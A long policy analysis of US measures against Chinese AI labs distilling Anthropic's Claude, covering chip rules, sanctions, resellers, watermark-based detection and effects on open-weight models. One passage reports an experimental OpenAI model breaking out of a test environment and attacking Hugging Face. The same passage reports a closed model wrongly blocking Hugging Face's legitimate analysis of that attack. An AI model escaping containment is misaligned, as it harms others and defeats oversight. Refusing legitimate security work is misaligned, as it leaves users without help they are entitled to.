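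The Commerce Department has clearer authority over access to advanced chips than over distillation. It already controls exports of these chips, and a data centre operator in Malaysia depends on American suppliers for them. The government doesn't have to show that anyone lied, stole a secret or broke Anthropic's terms, so it can restrict a lab just as easily if the lab denies distilling Claude.

The rule could make distillation less useful, because a lab with less computing power may get less out of the answers it collects. But a lab that can no longer rent enough chips in Johor also has more reason to distil, because Anthropic's chips generate the answers. This is a good argument for Amodei's view that governments should act on both chips and distillation, and for a policy linking the two, which IAPS found missing from NSTM-4.

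American policy on chips has moved in both directions, though. In January the administration relaxed its rules for selling two advanced chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to commercial buyers in China. According to Just Security, it began reviewing each licence application individually instead of presuming it would refuse. A Chinese lab that loses access to rented chips abroad might therefore be allowed to buy some at home, unless Commerce adds it to the Entity List.

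### Talks with China and action elsewhere

The United States first formally raised distillation with China in April. The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a message on 24 April and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security. In July the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency considered Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, Axios reported. The agency can investigate unfair foreign practices and propose tariffs in response, so it could eventually bring a trade case on that basis.

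China has denied the accusations and warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models, Martindale (2026) reported in September in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments could use it to discuss distillation, but distillation is closer to a trade dispute than to the accidents and military risks such channels usually cover.

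Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The new chip rule took effect the same day. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The leaders do not appear to have reached an agreement on distillation.

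Other governments also don't appear to have adopted measures aimed at distillation. Washington will need their help if it wants to shut down proxy services outside China, which is why H.R. 8283 would require a diplomatic strategy for working with allies. So far the clearest foreign response has concerned chips. After Commerce's November listings, Malaysia planned to put its data centres on alert about the blacklisted companies, according to a headline in The Business Times. Malaysia has a strong commercial reason to cooperate because its data centres need American chips. A government would have much less to lose by ignoring an American request if its territory hosted only a reseller of Claude accounts.

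The table compares these measures with what Amodei requested in July.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Comparison with Amodei's request |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4, the June memorandum and the September advisory | Issued, with no penalties for distillers | Help companies defend themselves, but do little to deter distillers |
| Antitrust protection for sharing information | Bill introduced in July | Anthropic asked for this in June; Amodei didn't mention it in July |
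| Entity List designations or sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July; none appears to have followed | Would fit his request for deterrence |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee in April; not law in mid-November | The closest match, because it targets foreign distillers and leaves open-weight models legal |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Announced in October | Voluntary standards for defence, with no penalties |
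| Disclosure of Chinese AI use | Under discussion in November | He didn't request it, and it wouldn't depend on distillation |
| China FIREWALL Act and section 1651 | Proposed in Congress | He didn't request them, and they concern Chinese models themselves |
| Commerce rule on overseas data centres | In force since 19 November | Fits his separate request for chip controls |
| Talks with China | AI safety channel agreed in September; chip disputes unresolved in November | He didn't ask for talks on distillation |

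## Can government measures be enforced?

Government measures can be enforced only in part. The US government can penalise distillation by a lab that depends on American chips, customers or capital, but it probably can't shut down the resellers who give Chinese labs access to Claude. The first reports that Chinese models were running late emerged in November 2026. Insiders attributed the delays partly to American companies' defences, and expected a new American chip rule to add to the delays.

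### One campaign, four steps

Alibaba's campaign of May to July should be the easiest to punish of all those Anthropic has described. It was by far the largest, and Alibaba does business in the United States. Someone would still have to detect the campaign, attribute it to Alibaba, reach the company or the people involved, and impose a cost greater than the gain. A penalty P deters a lab that weighs the risks only if

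P > G / (d × a × r)

To deter a lab from running a distillation campaign, the expected penalty has to exceed what the lab gains from the campaign. The expected penalty depends on the chance that someone detects the campaign, the chance that the government can then attribute it to the lab, and the chance that the government can reach the lab and decides to act. If these chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the penalty has to be about 3.7 times the gain. If the lab thinks Washington has only a one in ten chance of acting, the penalty has to be about 19 times the gain.

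Anthropic detected Alibaba's campaign, but only after Alibaba had collected tens of millions of answers, which no penalty can take back. If Alibaba had bought the same answers from resellers, Anthropic might have seen only ordinary customers.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), an economic analysis, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about penalties. In its model, a large enough finite fine always stops distillation completely. The result assumes that companies can detect distillation reliably and that the risk of detection grows as the distillation continues. These assumptions are reasonable for a lab that sends its own requests, but much less so for one that buys transcripts, because it can buy more of them without sending Anthropic any requests.

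The proof of attribution the government needs depends on the penalty. An Entity List designation requires far less than a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a trial, Alibaba's lawyers would point out that some of the same accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. They would also ask to see the logs and methods Anthropic has kept private. Both problems make a listing more practical than a prosecution.

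Measures would be very hard to enforce against the individuals, since the United States has no extradition treaty with China, but easier to enforce against Alibaba. In its June letter, as Uren quotes it, Anthropic pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York and that Alibaba answers to American investors and regulators.

A penalty would have to be large to deter distillation. At $12 per million tokens and 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost $18 million to $45 million. The gain may be much greater if the answers saved Alibaba research, and even a fine of several times that sum would do little harm to a company of its size. Losing chips or access to American investors would hurt far more, but those penalties also do the most damage to relations with Beijing. The administration had a listing of DeepSeek ready in June but held it back to avoid that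 damage.

### Why the resellers may survive

In a Lawfare article published on 3 July, Uren argues that the United States won't beat what he calls the distillation ecosystem. He starts with the resellers' ordinary customers, who would keep the resellers in business even if no lab bought transcripts.

He then describes how the trade has adapted to each barrier. Some suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, others handle payments, and others forge identity documents. If a forged document isn't enough, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the check in person. Uren concludes that the market will adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban. He writes that the export controls that briefly applied to Fable in June would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping almost everyone from using the model.

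Uren argues convincingly that access will continue, but large-scale distillation may not. A programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude to repair some code doesn't need to see its reasoning, whereas a lab wants millions of answers, preferably with the full reasoning traces. Hiding the traces and quickly banning heavy accounts can therefore make resellers' logs less useful for training without disrupting most of their ordinary business.

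Uren also thought direct action against named companies was more promising than disrupting the market, but he doubted that Washington would risk the trade relationship. His pessimism about action against labs is therefore mainly political.

### Identity checks

A government could require AI companies and cloud providers to verify their customers. Anthropic already does this in some cases. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*, it may ask a user for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which the company Persona processes.

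Uren's recruits show that such checks can't keep a determined reseller out, but the checks do make each account more expensive. They are close to useless against accounts that last, but could be a serious obstacle if Anthropic bans accounts quickly. Suppose a verified identity costs a reseller $20. At the pace of Alibaba's busiest day, an account that survives for a month collects about 26,000 exchanges, so Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take about 5,800 accounts and $116,000 in identities. If Anthropic banned each account within two hours, an account would collect only about 70 exchanges, and the same campaign would take nearly 2.2 million accounts and $43 million in identities.

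Business customers are harder to check. A cloud provider can confirm that a company in Singapore exists and pays its bills, but that doesn't show whose requests the company is passing on. A rule could make such companies verify their own customers, but a dishonest reseller would lie. Every honest customer would be inconvenienced and lose privacy, and small developers would probably find it hardest to comply.

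### Penalties on resellers

The legal case is strongest against resellers, especially those who use stolen cards or keys, but many resellers operate in China. The government may do better by targeting their equipment. Uren's newsletter also reports that the Justice Department seized cloud infrastructure used by the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate involved in scam compounds, and that the Treasury announced further sanctions on the group. Seizure could also work against a proxy service that rents servers from a company American authorities can reach.

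A reseller needs little more than accounts, a way to take payments and some rented servers, so it could soon start again under another name. Penalties would be more useful against a service that a lab owns, because the lab has something to lose. Anthropic says MiniMax owned such a service.

### Sanctions on labs that need chips

American measures can reach Moonshot, for example, through its suppliers. The lab rents computing power abroad, and overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The Commerce Department's November rule restricts that supply by requiring a licence once an overseas data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s.

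That threshold restricts pretraining much more than distillation. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need nearly eight months for a pretraining run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the size assumed earlier for a large model. Training on all of Alibaba's exchanges would take them about six weeks at the highest estimate of the exchanges' length and less than two days at the lowest. A lab that already has a good base model could therefore keep distilling below the threshold.

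Chinese labs can also reduce their dependence on chips that Washington controls. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. These substitutes will probably be slower or more expensive for some time, but each time Washington uses its control of chips, it gives Chinese labs more reason to switch.

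Alibaba has more to protect. When the Commerce Department listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex in November, Alibaba insisted that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and said it would fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Alibaba probably considers such listings damaging, since it is willing to fight one that names a single subsidiary.

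### What happened with smuggled chips

The Megaspeed case shows how slow this kind of enforcement can be. American investigators began looking into the suspected chip diversion in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, ChinaTechNews reports. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List in late November 2026, about two years after the investigation began and enough time for Moonshot to release four major models.

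Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. Chip suppliers and AI companies can both cut off a suspicious customer much faster than the government can build a case. Export controls probably helped, since Nvidia risked penalties if it kept selling. AI companies face no comparable legal risk when they sell answers to a distiller.

In most other ways, distillation is harder to police than chip smuggling. Chips are physical objects that sit in a building and draw power, so an inspector can count them, but a lab can copy Claude's answers in seconds and keep them on a disk that no American official will see. Even with chips, the Commerce Department had to base its listings on a suspected risk.

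The November rule on data centres had an effect much sooner because it applied to suppliers from the start. Within a week, Nvidia had halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a headline in The News International, and Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to a headline in The Business Times. But such a rule also affects buyers who have done nothing wrong.

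### Could a regulator tell from the finished model?

If a regulator could prove distillation by testing a model, it wouldn't have to trace fake accounts or rely on Anthropic's logs. Researchers have made a lot of progress on such tests, but mostly with small models and under favourable conditions.

The most direct evidence about current Chinese models comes from their writing style. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) tested how well three American models could tell which lab's model had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for most texts from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, but it attributed nearly every text from Kimi K3 to Claude. It made the same mistake with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Both models were released soon after campaigns that Anthropic had reported.

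This makes it more likely that K3 learned from Claude, though it doesn't show that K3 learned from Fable, as the White House claimed, rather than Opus. But style can mislead. Fable 5.2 attributed most texts from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to GPT, even though Alibaba ran the largest known campaign against Claude. (Anthropic linked that campaign to earlier versions of Qwen.) A model can also pick up Claude's style from web pages that Claude helped to write, or from another model that distilled Claude. A regulator could use style to decide which models to investigate, but not to impose sanctions.

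Watermarks could provide better proof. When Claude could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Readers can't see any difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the pattern. Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, and regulators can apply to use its detector, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

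A student model trained on watermarked answers can pick up a slight preference for the words the watermark's key selects. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper from Meta, found that student models learned about as well from watermarked text as from ordinary text, so a distiller wouldn't notice the watermark from a drop in quality.

Some watermarks work by labelling part of the vocabulary "green" at each position and making the teacher slightly favour green words. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a formula for testing a student for this preference:

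p ≤ exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of different passages the student continues, g is the share of its next words that are green, and γ is the share expected by chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the student had never learned from the teacher. Suppose half of all words are green, but 53 per cent of the student's next words are. With 1,000 passages the formula gives 0.17, which is too weak to support an accusation. With 10,000 it gives about one in 66 million, so a faint trace can become very strong evidence if the tester can test enough passages.

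Xu and colleagues also developed a stronger mark by favouring the green words that a student would learn most easily. In a test on school mathematics, it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, and the teacher was no less accurate than with the older method.

In the largest test, reported in *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained 1,200 student models on watermarked mathematical reasoning. They calculated how each student's text would change a small separate model, then compared that change with the changes produced by the teacher's text. They did this for the real key and for 999 decoy keys. If the real key gives the best match of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

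Chen and Du (2026) showed in *Poster* that a test for distillation can work without a watermark. They trained 50 comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers alone, then checked which group a suspect model resembled.

| Test | Evidence it needs | Students detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, watermark based on one preceding token | The student's text and the watermark key | 79% | 0.1% |
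| Chang and colleagues, watermark based on three preceding tokens | The same | 45% | 0.1% |
| Earlier watermark test, one preceding token | The same | 29% | 0.1% |
| Earlier watermark test, three preceding tokens | The same | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Chen and Du | The questions the lab asked, and the student's text or probabilities | 100% | About 2% |

Anthropic's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID that uses "a few" preceding words. When Chang and colleagues tested SynthID with three preceding tokens, they detected 78 per cent of 50 student models at the 0.1 per cent rate, a more encouraging result than their 45 per cent overall.

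Real campaigns would be much harder to detect, for several reasons:

- **Subject.** The students in the Meta study had learned mathematics from the teacher. When the researchers tested them on code or ordinary conversation, the new method detected none of them at the 0.1 per cent rate. A regulator therefore has to guess what a lab distilled. Many labs want Claude's code, where the watermark is weakest because there are fewer interchangeable words.
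- **Mixed data.** Detection was no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training examples carried the watermark. It passed 90 per cent when three-quarters did. A lab that combines answers from Claude, Gemini and its own models might escape.
- **Later training.** Further reinforcement learning left most students detectable, but further training on unmarked reasoning examples hid the watermark almost completely from tests that saw only the students' text.
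- **Size.** The largest student had 8.2 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has more than 300 times as many.

A lab that publishes its model's weights is easier to investigate than one that keeps them private. After the training that hid the watermark from text-only tests, an older method still detected 52 to 76 per cent of the students from their weights, at the 0.1 per cent rate. The method needed the exact answers the students had learned from, which a company might have in its logs. A regulator could not test the model Amodei fears most, one that a lab trains in secret for China's army.

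The watermark also came too late for the campaigns that started the dispute. In mid-August Anthropic was still planning to add it to older models, so the answers that Alibaba and Moonshot collected between May and July almost certainly don't carry it. Chen and Du's approach could apply to those answers, but it would be expensive. With 50 comparison models, the test's p-value can't fall below about 0.02, and reaching 0.001 would take 999 models. Chen and Du used comparison models with 3 billion parameters, and training 999 models the size of K3 would be impractical. The test also assumes that the suspect and the comparison models went through the same training.

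Even small error rates matter if a regulator tests many models. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, testing 50 innocent models gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing how open models descend from one another, treats a false accusation as worse than a missed detection, a priority that also makes sense for sanctions.

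Tests on real models are still inconclusive. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reported preliminary signs that DeepSeek-R1 might have learned from OpenAI's o1, but also that OpenAI's own GPT-OSS might have been influenced by a model family that includes R1. Independent checking is also difficult. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) can establish whether one model was trained independently of another, but they use the original developer's training data, which companies are reluctant to disclose.

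A successful test could show that a model learned from Claude, but the legal question would remain open because the test could not show whether the lab used stolen cards, bought transcripts or paid for an honest account. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the customer. The test would be most useful against a lab that buys transcripts, because account records may never lead to the buyer. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a method that may eventually cover labs that use a teacher model only for grading, as DeepSeek did in February. In the paper's experiments, student models inherited a mark from the teacher's scores alone.

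### The delays of November 2026

On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release that month. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same day, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek researchers had estimated internally that the company's lag behind the best American models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if it lost all access to distillation.

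These reports combine events that had already happened with forecasts, and company defences with government action:

| Reported effect | Cause | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November target | Partly company safeguards | Happened |
| Moonshot's work slowed, and it began distilling Google and Meta models | Company safeguards | Happened |
| Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia | No cause given, but probably the American chip rules | Happened |
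| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | The November chip rule | Possible |
| Moonshot's interval between major models grows from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas computing power | Possible |
| DeepSeek's lag grows to nine months | Complete loss of distillation | Possible |

The chip rule took effect only a week before the Reuters report, so it can't explain much of the delay to GLM-5.5 up to then. Company safeguards are a better explanation, but their measured effect is small. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, which would be a delay of about a month, and the source said the safeguards were only part of the reason.

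All of these claims come from anonymous insiders or from internal estimates that outsiders can't check. The insiders may know a great deal, but people at a Chinese lab might rather blame American restrictions than their own mistakes for a late model. New models are also often late for ordinary reasons. The labs had other options as well. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week and said a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

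DeepSeek's estimate is still the most useful figure on how much distillation matters. It implies that distillation gains the company three to six months, which is significant but far less than the 12 to 24 month lead Anthropic hopes for. It also assumes a complete cutoff, which Moonshot's move to Google and Meta shows is far off.

Moonshot's next release may provide better evidence. Kimi K4 would come out in about January 2027 on Moonshot's usual schedule. Constantin reports that losing all overseas computing power could delay it to around the middle of that year. But if K4 is that late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from losing chips and how much from losing access to Claude.

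## Would a crackdown restrict open models by another route?

Whether a crackdown would restrict open models depends on the penalties. If the government punished only the people who resell Claude accounts, American companies could keep using Chinese open-weight models. Full sanctions on Moonshot would probably force American cloud companies to stop offering Kimi K3, and many of their customers would have no other practical way to use it. Amodei didn't say which penalties he wanted, so his critics had good reason to ask what a crackdown would do to the open models that compete with Claude.

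### Is the distillation request needed for safety?

Two days after Amodei's post, Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt (2026) that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models but would ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He mainly argues that the safety tests Amodei proposes make the distillation request unnecessary, because they would catch dangerous abilities no matter how a model acquired them. He concludes that a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors.

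The best reply, which Masnick doesn't address, is that Amodei's post for Anthropic recommended testing to prevent misuse and misalignment, but a crackdown on distillation to limit China's power. A model could pass every safety test and still make China's army stronger, and a lab that built one in secret for the army would be unlikely to submit it for testing.

He is right about competition, though, because the models Amodei worries about are often the ones American companies download. Suppose distillation puts Kimi three months ahead of where it would otherwise be. A successful crackdown would delay both the Chinese army's and an American start-up's use of Kimi by three months. A government can't get the security benefit of slowing an open model without also delaying its other users.

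Masnick's phrase "all the conditions" is an exaggeration. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating groups of agents. He expects a crackdown to slow Chinese labs but not stop them. Open models from companies such as Mistral and Nvidia would be unaffected unless the government restricted distillation in general.

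Amodei's proposal for safety tests may be a bigger threat to open models than his distillation request. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose writer is neutral on open weights, calls Anthropic's position ambiguous. Amodei praised open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but according to the essay, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The essay also says that people who support a policy for other reasons should admit any incidental damage it does to open weights. Amodei doesn't mention in his post that a successful crackdown would make some open models worse.

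### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks made this charge long before Kimi K3. In October 2025, when he was still the White House's AI czar, he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

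Anthropic clearly has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors. Axios reported in July that K3 had outranked Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking at roughly 40 per cent lower cost. Anthropic also had a lot of revenue to protect. By August it was earning money at a rate of $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

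Amodei wrote that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Nobody can check his goal, but in August he made a claim on X that is easier to check, that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models.

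Those exemptions are a good answer to Sacks's complaint about safety rules, but Amodei's distillation request has no exemption for small companies. Whether it needs one depends on what the government prohibits. A penalty for using false identities and stolen cards wouldn't burden honest start-ups, but a general ban on distillation would burden almost every small developer. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions on Chinese labs, thinks such a ban would artificially protect two or three frontier labs at everyone else's expense.

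Sacks is an investor, and Gizmodo notes that questions about his position continued after he and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold large parts of their AI investments. His interests don't disprove his argument, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't disprove Amodei's. The charge still stands to the extent that Anthropic would benefit from even a narrow crackdown, and a broad one would have the effect Sacks describes whatever Amodei intends.

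Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes a related objection, that governments shouldn't use national security powers to enforce a company's intellectual property rights. It recommends that companies take such complaints to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports of infringing products. This would at least require Anthropic to prove its case. But the commission would need a patent, trademark, copyright or trade secret to enforce, and Anthropic's claims to those are mostly weak. A federal appeals court also held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power over imported "articles" doesn't cover data sent over the internet. If Anthropic won despite both problems, the commission would exclude the model from the American market, which is the outcome the article's title opposes.

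### AI companies also trained on other people's work

Masnick finds Washington's talk of theft "rich", because frontier labs built their own models from whatever they could get, and Anthropic downloaded pirated books. He regards training on books as a form of reading, not theft, and thinks AI companies that defend their training on those grounds should accept distillation too.

China's charge of a double standard rests partly on its Ministry of Commerce's claim that many American AI companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The ministry didn't name any, and even if it is right, those companies may have had permission. Moonshot AI's licence for K3, for example, allows people to use and modify the model and has no clause against training competitors on its outputs. A better example of a double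 standard is that nobody in Washington threatened xAI with sanctions after Elon Musk admitted that it had distilled OpenAI's models.

Restrictions on distillation can apply to non-American models too. Databricks, an American company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers from using the outputs to build, train or "distill" a competing product. A developer who distilled Kimi into a competing product through Databricks' service would break that rule, but could legally do the same with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

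Anthropic's best defence is to separate how a company gets its data from what it does with the data. In the authors' lawsuit, Anthropic won on the training claims and paid to settle the piracy claims. The same distinction would let a lab train on Claude's answers but not use false accounts and stolen cards to get them. Anthropic can therefore object to the fraud without contradicting itself. The company would find it much harder to defend its own training while asking Congress to outlaw training on Claude's outputs when the distiller paid for them honestly.

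### How much do Americans use these models?

American companies use Chinese open-weight models heavily, although the best-known figures probably exaggerate how much. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of token traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a service for switching between models, so it attracts developers looking for cheap alternatives. The Atlantic Council reports that nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator said they used open-weight models in their products. That figure includes American and European models.

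Some of these users would have trouble finding a replacement. In July an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web.

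Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones.

### What would happen to a company that runs Kimi K3?

K3's licence lets an American engineering company download the model and run it on its own servers to help its staff write software, without paying Moonshot or signing anything.

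A cloud company that sells access to K3, by contrast, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The requirement was new with K3. Companies could download earlier Kimi models and start selling access to them without such an agreement, so there was no contract with Moonshot for the government to prohibit.

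| Measure | Company that runs its own copy | Cloud company that sells access |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for resellers of Claude accounts | No change | No change |
| Entity List designation of Moonshot | Can keep using K3 | Can probably keep selling K3, but may need a licence to send Moonshot American technology |
| Full sanctions on Moonshot | Can probably keep using K3, though the law is unsettled | Has to end its agreement with Moonshot, and so probably has to drop K3 |
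| Rule against hosting K3 for others | Can keep using K3 | Has to stop |
| Rule against any use of K3 | Has to stop, but enforcement would be difficult | Has to stop |

The second row conflicts with some accounts of the Entity List. A source told Axios that listing Chinese labs would effectively cut off access to them for Americans without a licence. But the list covers exports, and a company that already has K3 doesn't need to send Moonshot anything to use it. A listing might still discourage cautious companies from using Moonshot's models.

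The effect of full sanctions would depend largely on whether downloading a model counts as doing business with its developer. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that a download could count as a transfer of "information", which is exempt. He thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit the use of downloaded models. A cloud company that has a contract with Moonshot couldn't rely on the exemption, because the contract is plainly a business transaction.

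The cloud company's customers could run K3 themselves, but just holding its 1.56 terabytes of weights in memory takes about 20 Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each. A large bank can afford that, but a five-person start-up usually can't. Full sanctions on Moonshot would therefore come close to banning K3 for small companies, while many large ones could keep using it.

Companies that build their own products on K3 are somewhere in between. Webull reports that Harvey, an American company that makes AI software for lawyers, trained K3 further to create a model called Tenet. K3's licence doesn't require a separate agreement for products that use the model only within specific features, so Harvey may not need one. If it runs Tenet itself and pays Moonshot nothing, it could probably keep doing so under sanctions. But its customers might not want to rely on a sanctioned company's work, even if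 it were legal. Sacks used Harvey as an example of the start-ups that he said restrictions on open models would cripple.

A rule against K3 itself would do the most damage. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to forbid American companies from hosting the model. In 2024 the department used those powers to prohibit products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services. It didn't have to show that the software worked badly, and it wouldn't have to show that Moonshot had distilled anything, so this route doesn't depend on Amodei's complaint.

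The government can't recall weights people have already downloaded, according to the same article, so even a complete ban would miss many copies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a ban is "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. He also expected free-speech objections under the First Amendment. But most established companies obey the law even when they're unlikely to be caught breaking it, so a ban would still remove K3 from much of American business.

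Penalties on resellers are clearly different from a ban, and an Entity List designation is mostly different. Full sanctions differ from a ban mainly for companies with their own servers. A narrower sanction that only cut off Moonshot's computing power for training would let American companies keep their hosting agreements, so K3's users would lose nothing immediately, although Moonshot might take longer to produce a successor.

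Suspicion about a model's origins could still affect companies. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as intellectual property theft could in effect restrict models that labs developed independently. A start-up can't examine Moonshot's training data, and tests for distillation are too unreliable to show that a model wasn't distilled. If using a distilled model might bring penalties, the safest choice would be to avoid all Chinese models, including any trained without Claude's outputs. A government could prevent much of this by promising not to punish anyone for using a model they had downloaded before the government named its developer.

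In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert warns that even the phrase "distillation attack" could do harm by making people associate all distillation with Chinese labs' abuse of American companies' APIs. He wants the companies to stop that abuse, but universities and businesses depend on distillation to adapt AI for their own use.

### Support from national security analysts

Some of the best arguments for a crackdown come from people who don't sell AI models. Fedasiuk wants the US government to sanction Chinese labs for industrial-scale fraud but keep distillation legal, and he thinks it already has the legal powers to impose those sanctions. He argues that a general ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. His proposal would give Amodei most of what he asked for and avoid the most serious objections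 to his request, but it could miss labs that buy transcripts from resellers.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author previously led AI diplomacy at the State Department, favours a tougher approach. It opposes a hasty ban on Chinese models but calls for the United States to "go on offense" against their developers, with stronger chip controls and sanctions for distillation. Its main reason is that China's army and security services use what these developers build. It also cites US government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

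The tests are good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, but they don't show that distillation weakened them. The argument about the army supports Amodei better, because it gives the government a reason to act whether or not Anthropic loses money. The article is also more candid than Amodei's post about the harm to open models, since it says that one aim is to make the next Chinese model harder to build.

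Sokhansanj shares some of these concerns but wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they adopt new restrictions. His caution makes most sense for measures that would affect American users. It is less relevant to punishing someone for paying with a stolen card, which doesn't require an estimate of how many months of development the model's answers saved.

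### How China has responded

Moonshot has denied distilling K3 from other models and attributes K3's abilities to its own innovations, according to *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The denial came before Anthropic's September report on Moonshot's use of Claude.

China's Commerce Ministry said in July that the American accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain their success, and that some already led the world. It also quoted American critics of restrictions, including nearly 200 start-ups that had asked the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The start-ups' concerns are good evidence of what American users could lose, but they are irrelevant to whether Moonshot used false accounts.

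Beijing may itself restrict the supply of open models. In an article that opposes an American ban, Lawfare mentions reports that the Chinese government is considering controls on the export of new open-weight models. Such controls wouldn't affect copies of Kimi K3 that Americans already have, but they could keep K4 out of the United States even if Washington never sanctions Moonshot.
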